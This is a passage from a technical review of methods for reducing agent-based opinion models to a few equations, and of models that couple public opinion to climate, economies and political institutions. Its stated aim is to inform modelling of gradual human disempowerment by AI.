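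Such an emulator can test thousands of settings with little compute, but it can't simply be plugged into a coupled model, where *b* changes every week as the source gains or loses weight. The coupled model requires the rate of change of *x* for the current *x* and *b*. An emulator can be enough if opinions settle much faster than the economy changes, because it can supply the resting value of *x* for each *b*.

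Neural networks and Gaussian processes can learn rates of change as well as final results. Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks Makyth Models*, used machine learning to find equations for a simulated market of 50,000 traders. Each trader has a mood between −1 and 1 that rises with good news, falls with bad news and otherwise drifts back to zero. Traders buy when their mood reaches 1 and sell when it reaches −1, after which it resets to zero. Other traders' purchases also act as good news, so when traders imitate one another strongly enough, buying sets off more buying and a bubble forms. Earlier researchers had derived an equation for the density of moods by hand, but it put this tipping point at too low a level of imitation.

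Fabiani and colleagues report that two kinds of learned equation locate the tipping point better. One describes the whole density of moods and needs a lot of training data, which are hard to collect near the tipping point because the simulation can run away. The other follows a single variable with noise. It is valid only near the tipping point, but it can estimate how long the market lasts before a bubble. They argue that the choice of equation should depend on the task. A model of disempowerment that runs for decades would need an equation that is valid over a wide range, unless it were used to study only one threshold.

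### Memory in place of a missing variable

A modeller may know that *x* alone does not determine its own future, but not which aggregate is missing. Past values of *x* can then stand in for it. The Mori–Zwanzig identity, from statistical physics, shows how:

xₜ₊₁ = M₀(xₜ) + M₁(xₜ₋₁) + … + Mₜ(x₀) + rₜ₊₁.

The first term is the best prediction from the present value alone. The other *M* terms are corrections based on earlier values. The remainder *r* depends on details of the initial population that *x* doesn't include, and modellers usually treat it as noise. They also drop the corrections based on the oldest values, which is reasonable if the effect of the missing details fades quickly.

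The population with unequal exposure gives a simple example in continuous time. Let *z* be agreement in the exposed half minus agreement in the unexposed half. The two equations for the halves then become

dx/dt = 0.03 − 0.04x − 0.01z
dz/dt = 0.04(1 − x) − (0.04 + h)z.

Solving the second equation for *z* and putting the result into the first gives

dx/dt = 0.03 − 0.04x − 0.0004 ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(0.04+h)(t−s)) [1 − x(s)] ds − 0.01 z(0) e^(−(0.04+h)t).

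The integral is the memory term, which adds up past disagreement with the source and gives less weight to older values. The last term is the effect of the unknown initial gap. The weight of a past value halves every 17 weeks without copying, every 5 weeks at *h* = 0.1, and in less than a week at *h* = 1. The present value is therefore almost enough when copying is fast.

An exponentially fading memory is equivalent to one extra variable, so a modeller who knows about *z* does not need the integral. Past values help when *z* is unknown, but they must be measured precisely, because a gap of 10 percentage points between the halves changes weekly growth by only 0.1 points, far too little to detect in an ordinary opinion poll.

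*Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading* (Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte, 2022) tests a reduced model with memory on a simulation of 5,000 agents with three opinions. At each step, every agent picks a random contact and may adopt that contact's opinion. Agents move from opinion 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1 more readily than in the other direction, so the share holding each opinion rises and falls in turn. The Mori–Zwanzig identity has no terms that mix values from different times, which keeps the number of terms to fit manageable. Five candidate functions and ten past values give 50 terms, whereas allowing every combination across times would give almost ten million.

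| Network | Useful memory |
|---|---|
| Everyone connected | The present value is enough |
| Two clusters with few ties between them | A drastic improvement from adding one earlier value; no visible gain beyond about ten values |
| Five clusters with few ties between them | Slight gains up to nearly 20 values |

When everyone was connected, sparse regression also recovered the known equation almost exactly, with a coefficient of 1.1353 where theory gives 1.135. Clusters make memory necessary for the same reason that unequal exposure does.

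Wulkow and colleagues measured these gains over 20 to 40 steps, and a good short forecast can come from a poor long-run model. For two clusters, their sparse fit with one earlier value gives the first opinion's share as

xₜ₊₁ = 1.9691xₜ − 0.9700xₜ₋₁.

This is close to assuming that each change will be 97% of the one before. Over several hundred steps, however, the equation predicts that the share will fall below zero and then fade away, while in the simulation the opinion keeps coming back. A coupled model of disempowerment would need an equation that is also accurate over these longer periods.

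### Populations of language models

Running thousands of language models is expensive, and their behaviour follows no rule that a modeller could average by hand. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) replaces each one with a rule that has only a few parameters. It fits the rule to a language model's decisions on prompts from an existing simulation, to reproduce that simulation's overall outcome. It also predicts how the error changes with the number of agents and checks the predictions blind. The result is still an agent-based model, but its rules may be simple enough for an ordinary closure. *MF-LLM* (2025) also uses mean-field ideas, but still uses a language model for each agent's decision, so it doesn't produce a small set of equations.

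El and colleagues derive a mean-field equation for each agent's average opinion mᵢ, between −1 and 1:

dmᵢ/dt = [tanh(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ + gᵢ) − mᵢ]/τ.

Here Jᵢⱼ is the influence of agent *j* on agent *i*, gᵢ is agent *i*'s own leaning, β is its sensitivity to others, and τ sets the speed of change. The approximation ignores correlations between agents. It reduces 2ⁿ possible states to *n* equations, still one per agent. If all agents were alike, one equation would be enough. That equation would allow two opposite majorities if the agents had no leaning of their own and β times the total influence on each agent exceeded 1.

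Two other papers group agents by what they remember. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents choose between two words, and the equations track the share of agents with each possible memory. In most cases, a large population settles on one word, and every agent's memory then contains only that word. With some pairs, such as "old" and "young" among agents running Llama, the population stays mixed.

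*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) studies agents that try to agree on a name. A listener who rejects the speaker's word adds it to a personal list. If the listener accepts the word, both agents keep only that word. With *m* possible words, the full mean-field model has 2^*m* − 1 dimensions, or 1,023 for ten words. The paper groups agents by the length of their lists, as heterogeneous mean-field theory groups people by their number of contacts. For a large vocabulary, this reduces the problem to one equation with one unknown.

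These results concern AI agents that influence one another. A model of disempowerment also has to include people, and the papers give no reason to think that people respond to an AI source by the same rules.

### When a slow variable leaves the training range

A learned equation or emulator is reliable only under conditions similar to those in its training data. This limitation is serious in a coupled model, because the economy or the state can slowly push opinions into conditions that the training runs never covered.

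An emulator of the two-contact rule with *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.02 might learn the low-agreement state from runs with *b* between 0 and 0.1. A smooth curve through the resting values given earlier for this range, extended to *b* = 0.13, gives agreement of about 23%. The true value is 99%, because the low-agreement state no longer exists at that value of *b*.

An equation for the rate of change can predict the jump without any data from beyond the threshold, provided its training runs started from every level of agreement. This works because the effect of *b* on that rate has the same form on both sides of the threshold. Simulations can provide such runs, but data from a real society cover only the levels of agreement it has been through.

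Equation-free computation is not limited to a training range, because it runs new short bursts of simulation at whatever value the slow variable reaches. A modeller could combine the two approaches by using a learned equation for most of the calculation, checking it against occasional bursts, and retraining it when the results differ.

The bursts would also be wrong if the agents' own rules changed. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, the outcome depended on which language model and which pair of words were used, so an equation fitted to one model may fail for its successor. People may also respond differently to a source once they depend on it for income, and a simulation based on their earlier behaviour would not include that change.

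## What have models that couple opinions to the climate shown?

Climate projections usually take future emissions from a fixed scenario, so the people in them never react to the warming. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have replaced the scenario with equations for public behaviour. In their models, warming changes behaviour, which changes emissions, which in turn change the warming. These are the best-developed models in which opinions are one part of a larger system, and several of them describe the whole public by a single number, a share of the population.

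### One equation for the public

Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, divide people into mitigators, who cut their emissions, and non-mitigators. Each person samples others at a rate κ per year. If the other person's choice brings a higher payoff, the first person switches to it with a probability proportional to the difference. The share of mitigators, *x*, then follows

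dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[−β + f(T) + δ(2x − 1)].

Here β is the net cost of cutting emissions, and δ is the strength of social norms, which favour whatever the majority does. The incentive from warming follows an S-shaped curve:

f(T) = f_max/(1 + e^(−ω(T − T_c))).

The function f is small while the temperature *T* is well below a critical value T_c, and it levels off at f_max. People respond to a forecast of *T* that extends the trend of the past ten years. Bury and colleagues make opinions affect the climate in turn by multiplying the baseline emissions in a simple carbon and temperature model by 1 − x.

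Like the standing example, this equation assumes that everyone mixes with everyone. But here people copy a choice only if it has a higher payoff, so copying can change the average. They also never reconsider independently, so a population without mitigators will never gain any.

Norms mainly delay mitigation. If β and δ are both 1 and 5% of people are mitigators, the square bracket equals f − 1.9, so mitigation spreads only once the incentive f exceeds 1.9. When 95% are mitigators, f only has to exceed 0.1. In the simulations, which start with 5% mitigators, strong norms held mitigation back for decades. They hardly sped it up later, because by then the warming itself was the main incentive.

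The learning rate κ had a large effect. With an incentive of 5, the share of mitigators takes about 75 years to rise from 5% to 95% if κ is 0.02, but under eight years if κ is 0.2. Bury and colleagues used these two values in their worst and best cases. In their model, warming peaked at 2.2 °C with very rapid learning and at 3.5 °C when learning took about a generation. The initial share of mitigators made little difference.

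The feedback can also reverse the effect of a change. A weaker sun always reduces warming in the climate model alone, but it raises peak warming in the coupled model, because slower warming gives people less reason to act and the additional carbon outweighs the weaker sun. Testing the two parts separately would not have revealed this.

*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) used the same equation with a climate that releases extra carbon above a critical temperature. The learning rate again mattered most. With strong norms (δ = 3), mitigators stay rare if they start rare, until the incentive exceeds roughly β + δ. A sudden release of carbon can push the incentive above that level, so a climate tipping point can trigger one in public behaviour.

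### Extreme weather, psychology and politics

*Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage et al., 2018) connects the climate model C-ROADS to the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts what people do from their attitudes, the social norms they perceive and how much control they think they have. In the combined model, higher temperatures make extreme heat more frequent. People notice unusual heat, adjust their attitudes and gradually forget it. They don't copy one another, because the social norm is a fixed setting that doesn't change as more people cut their emissions.

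The team ran 766,656 simulations, each with a different combination of settings. Warming by 2100 ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 °C, compared with 4.9 °C without the social model. That 2.8 °C range is nearly as wide as the 3.5 °C range from uncertainty about the physical climate. It shows how much the projections depend on the social assumptions, but it doesn't give the probability of any outcome. The baseline is also high by current standards, since Carbon Brief's *How to model society's response to climate change* reports that society has moved away from pathways that could lead to 4–5 °C.

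Projected warming depended most on the shape of people's response to extreme events, the combination of perceived norms and perceived control, and whether changes in behaviour accumulate. With reversible changes, such as driving less, warming stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C whatever the other settings. Lasting changes, such as insulated homes and new regulations, produced the full range of 3.4 to 6.2 °C. A model of disempowerment would also have to distinguish temporary changes, such as a boycott that ends after a month, from lasting ones, such as a law that remains in force.

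Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, also included politics and technology. They combined feedbacks that researchers in several disciplines had documented into one simplified model. They used observations to narrow the range of parameters, then simulated 100,000 possible futures. These fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 of 1.8 to 3.6 °C above the 1880–1910 average.

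Public perceptions of climate change helped explain the differences between these futures, as did the cost and effectiveness of future technology and how responsive political institutions were to public pressure. Responsiveness is a property of the political readout, so two countries with the same public opinion can follow different emissions paths. A modeller who measured opinion perfectly would still have to estimate how strongly the state reacts to it.

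### Two opinions or a hundred?

Dividing everyone into mitigators and non-mitigators leaves out people with mild or mixed views. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *When Simple is Enough*, tested how much this matters. They combined two opinion models with two environmental models and ran each combination both with a spectrum of opinions and with only two.

In the imitation model, people belong to categories spaced evenly between −1 and 1, and a category grows if its payoff is above average. The comparison is between a version with two categories and one with 100. The other opinion model is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people feel a lasting pull towards their private opinions. The two environments are a climate model like the one above and a landscape of forest and grassland, where average opinion adds to or subtracts from forest growth.

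The measure of disagreement is the relative integrated absolute error,

RIAE = ∫|f₁ − f₂| dt / ∫|f_ref| dt,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two versions' results over time and f_ref is whichever of them serves as the reference. An error of 10% means that the gap between the curves averages a tenth of the reference curve's average size. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues varied one parameter at a time over ranges of values.

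| Opinion model | Environment | Typical error | Larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Climate | Below 15% | Not linked to a particular setting |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Climate | Below 10% | When people are very susceptible to influence |
| Imitation | Forest | Below 10% | When opinion responds weakly to the forest or affects it strongly |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Forest | Very small for forest cover, higher for opinion | When forest turns back into grassland very slowly |

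They recommend two opinions as a practical substitute for the full spectrum in ordinary conditions, but recommend the full spectrum when people are highly susceptible or the environment changes very slowly, especially near a critical transition. These exceptions are a concern for a model of disempowerment because it would combine a persuasive source with slow institutions and might be used to look for tipping points. The tests changed only one parameter at a time, so they don't show how large the error becomes when several of these conditions occur together.

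### What the comparison tested

For the imitation model, going from 100 categories to two is a real reduction, because the two shares add up to one and a single equation is enough. In the forest version, the payoff of a category is proportional to its opinion, and the mean opinion *m* therefore obeys

dm/dt = κr(2F − 1)V.

Here *F* is the share of land covered by forest, *r* is how strongly opinion responds to it, and *V* is the variance of opinions. With two categories, *V* is 1 − m², so the equation is closed. With 100 categories, *V* depends on the whole distribution. If people start out evenly spread across the 100 categories, *V* is about 0.34, compared with 1 for an even split between two categories, so the mean initially moves about a third as fast.

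Both versions eventually reach the same extreme, because the category with the highest payoff is always at one end of the scale. The table shows the solution for κ = 0.05, *r* = 1 and forest cover fixed at 90%.

| Time | Mean opinion, two categories | Mean opinion, 100 categories | RIAE up to this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 164% |
| 125 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 17% |
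| 1,250 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 8% |

The two models can therefore look very different or almost identical, depending on when the comparison stops. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues ran their forest simulations until the system settled, and they acknowledge that focusing on long-term behaviour could miss short-lived differences. A low long-run error is weak support for using two opinions in a model of disempowerment, where the speed of the transition determines how much time people have to respond.

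The percentage error in temperature also understates the problem, because it is measured against total warming, part of which happened before the opinion model was switched on. If warming averages 2.5 °C, an error of 10% is 0.25 °C. If opinions can change that average by only 1 °C, the error is 25% of their entire effect.

The test is different for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because the two-opinion version still simulates every agent's exact opinion, then replaces each with its sign, 1 or −1, before averaging. The test measures the error from averaging signs instead of exact opinions. It doesn't show that a modeller could follow opinions with fewer variables, since the two-opinion version needs as many equations as the spectrum version. If everyone's opinion is 0.2, the average is 0.2 in the spectrum version and 1 in the two-opinion version. In the climate model, an average of 0.2 cuts emissions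 to 40% of the baseline, and an average of 1 cuts them to zero. The small errors suggest that such cases were rare or brief in the settings tested.

Another weakness of the comparison with the forest is that the two versions started from different opinions, with all agents at zero in one and half at each extreme in the other. The measured error therefore mixes the effect of the readout with the effect of the starting opinions.

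### A new equilibrium every day

*Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) assumes that opinions change much faster than the climate. At each one-day time step, the model uses the value at which opinions would settle instead of simulating the agents. This method is called adiabatic elimination.

Their agents remember the last 25 opinions they heard and express the more common one. A committed minority, with share *C*, always speaks for climate action. If a fraction *r* of what people hear favours action, the fraction of what they say that favours it is

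C + (1 − C)Φ(r),

where Φ(r) is the probability that most of an agent's 25 memories favour action. Opinions have settled when this fraction equals *r*. If *C* is below about 0.31, a population that starts with little support for action keeps it low. Above that, everyone comes to support action, and the change is permanent because nobody is committed to the other side.

*C* starts at 0.1, and each extreme weather event raises it by 0.014, an effect that fades over the following years. From these numbers, we estimate that the committed minority averages about 0.19 at the temperature of 2020 and only 0.22 after 5 °C of warming, so the average never reaches the threshold. A run tips only if several events occur close together by chance. About 40% of the 10,000 runs tipped, while a model that used the average number of events would never tip. Wyse and colleagues chose the parameters to make tipping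 happen in about half of the runs, so the 40% is not a forecast.

The model shows how elimination can go wrong. In a run that tips around 2090, emissions fall in a single day from about 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to about −11 billion. Replacing power stations and vehicles would take decades, even if everyone changed their mind overnight. Elimination is also least accurate at a tipping point like this one.

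Bury and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people change too slowly to be modelled as adjusting at once. In their model, that simplification would be reasonable only if the whole population could change its behaviour within five years, which they consider implausible. The two positions are compatible if people's stated opinions change much faster than their behaviour. A modeller could then eliminate opinions but keep a separate equation for behaviour, equipment or laws.

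### Groups with different interests

A model that tracks opinion as a single share of the population can fail even when that share changes at the right speed. *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (Shu and Fu, 2023) couples a uniform population to a forest that dies back when temperatures are unfavourable. In most of its simulations, either everyone or nobody ended up mitigating. *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?* (Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu, 2025) splits this population into a rich quarter and a poor three quarters. The poor have more to lose from a damaged environment, and the two groups have different mitigation costs. A homophily parameter sets how much people ignore the other group, from 0 (they value both groups' behaviour equally) to 1 (they consider only their own group's).

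The effect of homophily depends on the circumstances:

- **When conditions favour mitigation**, mixing helps. The poor persuade the rich, and forest cover reaches about 80% over a wide range of temperatures. With complete homophily, the rich never join in, and cover is mostly around 50%.
- **When conditions discourage it**, mixing can be harmful. In one simulation, half of each group mitigates at the start. The rich then draw the poor into inaction and the forest dies. With complete homophily, the poor go on to mitigate by themselves, and forest cover stabilises at about 45%.

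In an earlier model with the same two groups, homophily always increased warming. Wisniewski and colleagues found that the two groups behaved like a uniform population only when there was no homophily. As with unequal exposure to a source, a single share for the whole population is not enough when the groups are separate. A modeller who used one couldn't tell whether more contact between the groups would help or harm.

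The readout must also distinguish the two groups, because in this model mitigation by a rich person can have *s* times as much effect as mitigation by a poor person. Suppose that *s* is 3 and a quarter of the population mitigates. If those people are all rich, they have as much effect as 75% of the population would if everyone were poor. Influence over AI policy could be at least as unequal.

### The limits of the climate analogy

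These models show that a small opinion module can run inside a larger system and reveal effects that neither part has alone. But two features of the climate make it an easier case than disempowerment.

Temperature responds slowly and depends on emissions built up over many years, so if a model overestimates mitigation in one decade and underestimates it in the next, much of the error cancels. But a vote or a change of government can depend on opinion in a particular week, so an error that hardly affects the climate could change a political outcome.

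The more important difference is that the feedback in Bury and colleagues' equation corrects itself, though possibly too late, while the feedback from a dominant source can reinforce itself. In the equation, warming always increases the incentive to mitigate, which reduces further warming. Thermometers measure the temperature regardless of what people believe about it, but a dominant source can change what people hear, including what they hear about the source.

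The climate model closest to this situation is in *Climate-denying rumor propagation in a coupled socio-climate model* (Satheesh Kumar, Bauch and Anand, 2025). People hear rumours that climate change isn't real and come to believe or reject them. Individual rumours last for weeks or months, so the model treats a believer as someone who accepts a whole series of them. The probability that a hesitant person believes is proportional to e^(−vT), so warming gradually discredits the rumours. In the baseline run, 80% of people end up rejecting them. Believers in the model can't make later rumours more convincing or hide the warming from others.

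Suppose we change Bury and colleagues' equation so that a source makes people underestimate the temperature rise by a fraction *u*, and the incentive becomes f((1 − u)T) instead of f(T). If we ignore the forecast and set f_max = 5, ω = 3 and T_c = 2.5, the incentive at 3 °C of warming is 4.1 when people perceive the temperature correctly and 1.2 when *u* is 0.3. When 5% of people are mitigating and β and δ are both 1, mitigation spreads only if the incentive exceeds 1.9. It therefore spreads if people perceive the temperature correctly and declines if *u* is 0.3, even though the physical climate is the same.

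In a model of disempowerment, lost human influence would replace temperature, and *u* would grow with the source's weight. People who would oppose the loss if they saw it might then never start resisting.

The contrast is partly a matter of degree, because people also learn about the climate through the media. Wyse and colleagues assume that people recognise climate change as the cause of extreme weather, and Beckage's model includes noticing and forgetting. But both models keep the rules of perception fixed while the rest of the system changes. Anyone adapting either model to disempowerment would have to make those rules depend on where people get their information. Otherwise, they would be assuming from the start that people can see what is happening to them.

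## How have opinions been coupled to economies and political institutions?

In the climate models, opinions act on something outside society, whereas in an economy people's own choices set the wages and profits they later respond to. One group of researchers has derived a reduced model of such an economy from a model of individual households. Most models that couple culture to political institutions have instead started from equations for whole groups.

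### An economy of households that copy each other

*Macroscopic approximation methods for the analysis of adaptive networked agent-based models* (Kolb, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) simulates 200 households that invest their savings in either a "dirty" sector, which burns fossil fuel, or a "clean" one. The choice of sector represents an opinion. The households share 2,000 ties, an average of 20 each, although the simulation captions give an average of 10.

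From time to time a household looks at one of its contacts. If the contact invests in the other sector, the household drops the tie with probability φ and links to someone who invests as it does. Otherwise it may copy the contact's choice, with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−8(F′ − F)/(F′ + F))),

where F is its own consumption and F′ the contact's. (The paper prints the opposite sign, but its text says that households favour better-off acquaintances.) A household copies a contact who consumes twice as much in about 94% of cases, and one who consumes half as much in about 6%. The standard value of φ is 0.5, and 5% of all events are random.

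The households also affect one another through markets. A sector's returns fall as it accumulates capital, and wages depend on the capital in both sectors. The dirty sector's fuel becomes more expensive to extract as it runs out, while the clean sector becomes more productive with experience. A household that switches sectors keeps its old capital, which wears out at 6% per unit of time, so the economy changes more slowly than households' choices.

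In the simulations, the dirty sector pays better at first, and most households invest in it. Extraction costs start to rise noticeably around time 100. By about time 200, the dirty sector is no longer productive, and nearly all households have moved to the clean one.

### From 200 households to nine equations

| Step | Detail it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pair approximation | Each household's choice and every tie | Three numbers: the balance between clean and dirty investors, the balance between clean–clean and dirty–dirty ties, and the share of mixed ties |
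| Mean capital per group | 400 individual capital holdings | Four totals: the clean and dirty capital that each group of investors owns |
| Limit of many households | Chance | Equations without noise |

With the fossil stock and the clean sector's knowledge, this makes nine variables.

The second step assumes that all households investing in the same sector have the same income, and that a household that switches sectors takes its group's average capital with it. Kolb and colleagues also replace the S-shaped copying probability with a linear one. The third step works because copying depends on relative consumption, so household size cancels out as the number of households grows.

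If both groups have equally many ties on average, and leaving out the random events, the share *n* of clean investors follows

dn/dt = (1 − φ)(ρ/2)(p₊ − p₋).

Here ρ is the share of active links, p₊ is the probability that a dirty investor copies a clean contact, and p₋ is the probability of the reverse. Both probabilities depend on the two groups' average consumption, and therefore on capital, wages and returns. The investment choices determine where new capital goes, which completes the loop between a socially transmitted choice and an economy. Kolb and colleagues derived every term in this loop from rules for individuals.

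### How well the nine equations do

Kolb and colleagues compared the equations with the mean of 50 simulation runs. Before and after the shift to clean investment, the equations stayed within the standard error of that mean. The equations reproduced the timing of the shift fairly well, though it came slightly too early.

The largest error was in the dirty capital held by clean investors, which peaked much more sharply in the equations than in the simulation. In the equations, all dirty investors have the same income, so they all become likely to switch at the same moment and take their old capital with them. In the simulation, poorer households tend to switch earlier than richer ones, which spreads the change out. The pair approximation adds to the error because a household that has just switched still has the contacts of its former group. Kolb and colleagues suggest tracking the variance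 and skewness of capital as well as its mean.

Part of the difference may come from averaging the runs. Some runs shift earlier than others, so the mean changes more gradually than any single run does.

Kolb and colleagues also used the equations to search for equilibria, holding the fossil stock constant and varying how strongly experience raises the clean sector's productivity. Over a range of values they found two stable states, one with mostly dirty investment and little clean knowledge, the other with mostly clean investment and much more clean knowledge. A temporary tax or regulation could push the economy from one state to the other, and the economy would stay there after the policy ended. If the dirty sector's productivity falls below about 1.4 (the standard value is 4), the two states merge and the shift becomes smooth.

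These results come from the equations without noise. With 200 households, chance could move the economy between the two states, as it moves opinion between stable majorities.

### The delay that a well-mixed model misses

When households drop contacts more readily (a higher φ), the shift to clean investment comes much later, even though clean capital already pays better. This is partly because a household that drops a contact doesn't copy it. But rarer copying doesn't explain the whole delay. Kolb and colleagues ran a version in which copying was just as rare but every household could meet every other, and it did not reproduce the delay. In the network, few ties between clean and dirty investors remain, so most dirty investors have no clean investor to copy.

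A well-mixed model has n(1 − n) in place of ρ/2 in the equation for *n*. We can compare the two models for an evenly split population with 20 ties per person, equal incomes and no random events. The earlier formula for people who drop contacts implies that *n* changes 84% as fast in the network model as in the well-mixed one at φ = 0.5, and 53% as fast at φ = 0.8. The groups separate completely at φ = 0.9, or at φ = 0.8 if each person has ten ties.

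Kolb and colleagues' main test compared their nine equations with the simulation at φ = 0.5, where their well-mixed version also matched the network version quite well. The test therefore supports the treatment of capital more than it supports the extra variables for ties. A comparison at a high φ would be more informative for a model of disempowerment, in which supporters and opponents of AI might stop talking to each other.

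Kolb and colleagues conclude that households which imitate better-off peers will not start a transition by themselves, because they copy whatever is already profitable. If people copied those who prosper by relying on AI, culture would similarly reinforce an economic trend already under way. Resistance to that trend would have to come from something else, such as a norm that people follow even when it leaves them worse off.

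### When the differences between households drive the economy

Replacing each group with its average is harder to justify in *Emergent inequality and business cycles in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (Asano, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), where households copy each other's savings rates. In the 2019 preprint, *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model*, each household waits for a time that averages τ, then adopts the savings rate of the neighbour who consumes the most, with an error of up to one percentage point.

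If τ is short, everyone saves little. Someone who cuts saving can consume more at once, and others copy the new rate before its cost appears. For very short τ, savings are close to zero and the economy stays poor. For longer waits, savers have time to become rich and attract imitators. As long as households behave alike, their common savings rate is close to

s* = (1 − e^(−δτ/2))/(2 − e^(−δτ/2)),

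where δ is the rate at which capital wears out. If τ is the time in which half of the capital would wear out, the formula gives 23%. The rate that maximises long-run consumption is 50%.

Above a τ of about 250, the population splits. Some households save about 90% of their income and become rich, while others save about 5% and stay poor. The economy then goes through a cycle:

1. Most households are poor, so capital is scarce and earns high returns. The rich savers consume the most, and others copy their savings rate.
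2. As more people save, capital becomes plentiful and returns fall. The savers now consume little.
3. A rich household copies someone with a low savings rate and goes on a spending spree. Its consumption is suddenly the highest around, so its neighbours copy it.
4. The new spenders run down their capital, and most households become poor again.

The booms and slumps occur without any outside shock. Averaged over time, total output is 10.15, close to the ideal of 10 in the standard model of a single rational household, and the aggregate savings rate is within 1% of the best value. An equation that used this average savings rate would predict the right level of output but would miss the booms, the slumps and the division into rich and poor.

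Adding a second group with its own average capital might not be enough, because the household that starts a boom has just changed its savings rate but still owns a saver's capital, and the group average hides this. Averages are informative in Kolb and colleagues' model, where a household compares itself with one random contact, but less so in Asano and colleagues' model, where it copies the most extreme one. Attention on large platforms may work more like Asano and colleagues' rule, if a few conspicuous successes reach everyone. An aggregate for such a culture would have to describe the top of the distribution as well as its middle.

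The model is qualitative and is not presented as a description of how people actually save. But it gives a reason to treat the speed of cultural change with care. If AI shortened the time between imitations, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests it could, households in this model would save less and the economy would become poorer, even though nobody's aims had changed.

### Culture and political power in two equations

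Neither of these models has a government. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, model a society of two groups, such as an elite and the rest of the population. Members of one group hold either of two cultural traits. The cultural variable *q* is the share of that group with the first trait, and the political variable β is the group's weight in public decisions. The government chooses the policy that maximises

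(1 − β)u + β[q u₁ + (1 − q)u₂],

where *u* is the welfare of the uniform group, and u₁ and u₂ are the welfare of people with each trait. The same *q* that has its own equation therefore also enters the political decision directly, with no separate readout to estimate.

The two variables change from one period to the next according to

β′ − β = α(β, q′) · P(β, q′)
q′ − q = q(1 − q) · S(β′, q′),

where β′ and q′ are the new values and α is a positive speed.

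*P* is the policy the government would choose if it could bind itself, minus the policy it actually chooses. Suppose workers would work harder if they could count on low taxes. Once they have done the work, a government that mostly serves the elite gains by taxing them heavily, so workers don't believe a promise of low taxes and work less. *P* is then negative for the tax rate, and the elite's weight β falls because the elite gives workers more power to make low taxes credible.

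*S* is the first trait's advantage in spreading. The second equation has the same form as Bury and colleagues' equation for climate mitigators. Bisin and Verdier list individual processes that lead to it, including people who meet at random and imitate whoever is better off, and parents who try to pass on their own trait, but they did not derive it from a simulation. None of these processes includes a social network. In the imitation version, adding a network would replace q(1 − q) with ρ/2, as it did for the investors. If people with different traits had few ties to each other, culture would respond slowly to a change in political power, however large *S* was.

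### When culture and institutions reinforce each other

Bisin and Verdier determine whether the two variables reinforce each other by finding where each would settle if the other were held fixed. Let β(q) be the political weight that results from a fixed culture q, and q(β) the culture that results from a fixed political weight β. Culture and institutions are complements if the slopes of these two curves have the same sign, and substitutes if the signs are opposite.

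If each variable is stable by itself, substitutes always return to rest after a small disturbance, possibly with swings. Complements return only if

(slope of β(q)) × (slope of q(β)) < 1,

and they do so without swings. This is the same test as k₁k₂ < r₁r₂ in the opening section, because the slopes there are k₁/r₁ and k₂/r₂.

Suppose a reform would raise β by 6 percentage points if culture stayed fixed. The total rise is 6/(1 − 0.4) = 10 points with slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, and 6/(1 + 0.4), or about 4.3 points, with slopes of −0.5 and 0.8. Bisin and Verdier call the proportional difference between the total rise and the initial 6 points the cultural multiplier, which is about 0.67 in the first case and −0.29 in the second. Someone who measured the reform's effect over a few years, before culture had moved, would record 6 points in both cases.

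They work out one society of each kind:

- **Complements.** The elite consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live off taxes, and a bourgeoisie that shares the workers' values. As workers gain power and taxes fall, aristocrats have less reason to raise their children in the old ways. A smaller aristocracy makes the elite more willing to share power. Depending on where it starts, the society either democratises or remains stuck with heavy taxes and a weak economy.
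- **Substitutes.** Some citizens are civic-minded, which keeps corrupt officials in check. Wider political representation encourages this trait, but once it is common, there is less need to give citizens formal power. Part of the reform's effect is lost.

The second case describes a risk that a purely self-reinforcing model of disempowerment would leave out. A watchful public may make formal protections seem unnecessary, so few may remain when the public stops paying attention.

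Bisin and Verdier also consider a society in which both groups are culturally divided and institutions adjust much faster than culture. They eliminate the institutional variable β and keep only the cultural variables, which is the reverse of eliminating fast opinions. If the spread of a trait in one group raises β while the spread of a trait in the other lowers it, the two traits can rise and fall in turn, as prey and predator populations do.

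The political equation would need to change before it could represent gradual disempowerment. In the basic model, power moves between groups because the move leads to better policies by the government's current standards. The equation has no term for how much the state depends on its people, so a group that became economically useless could keep its political weight forever.

### Models from 2026

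Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction*, use two equations from the ecology of competing species. With *L* for the power of the state and *Z* for that of society, both between 0 and 1,

dL/dt = L(1 − L − a₁₂Z)
dZ/dt = rZ(1 − Z − a₂₁L).

The coefficients a₁₂ and a₂₁ measure how strongly each side holds the other back, and *r* sets how fast society adjusts. The model has no variable for opinion, so two societies with the same power but opposite views about AI would have the same future. Kavadar and colleagues assumed both equations instead of deriving them from agents.

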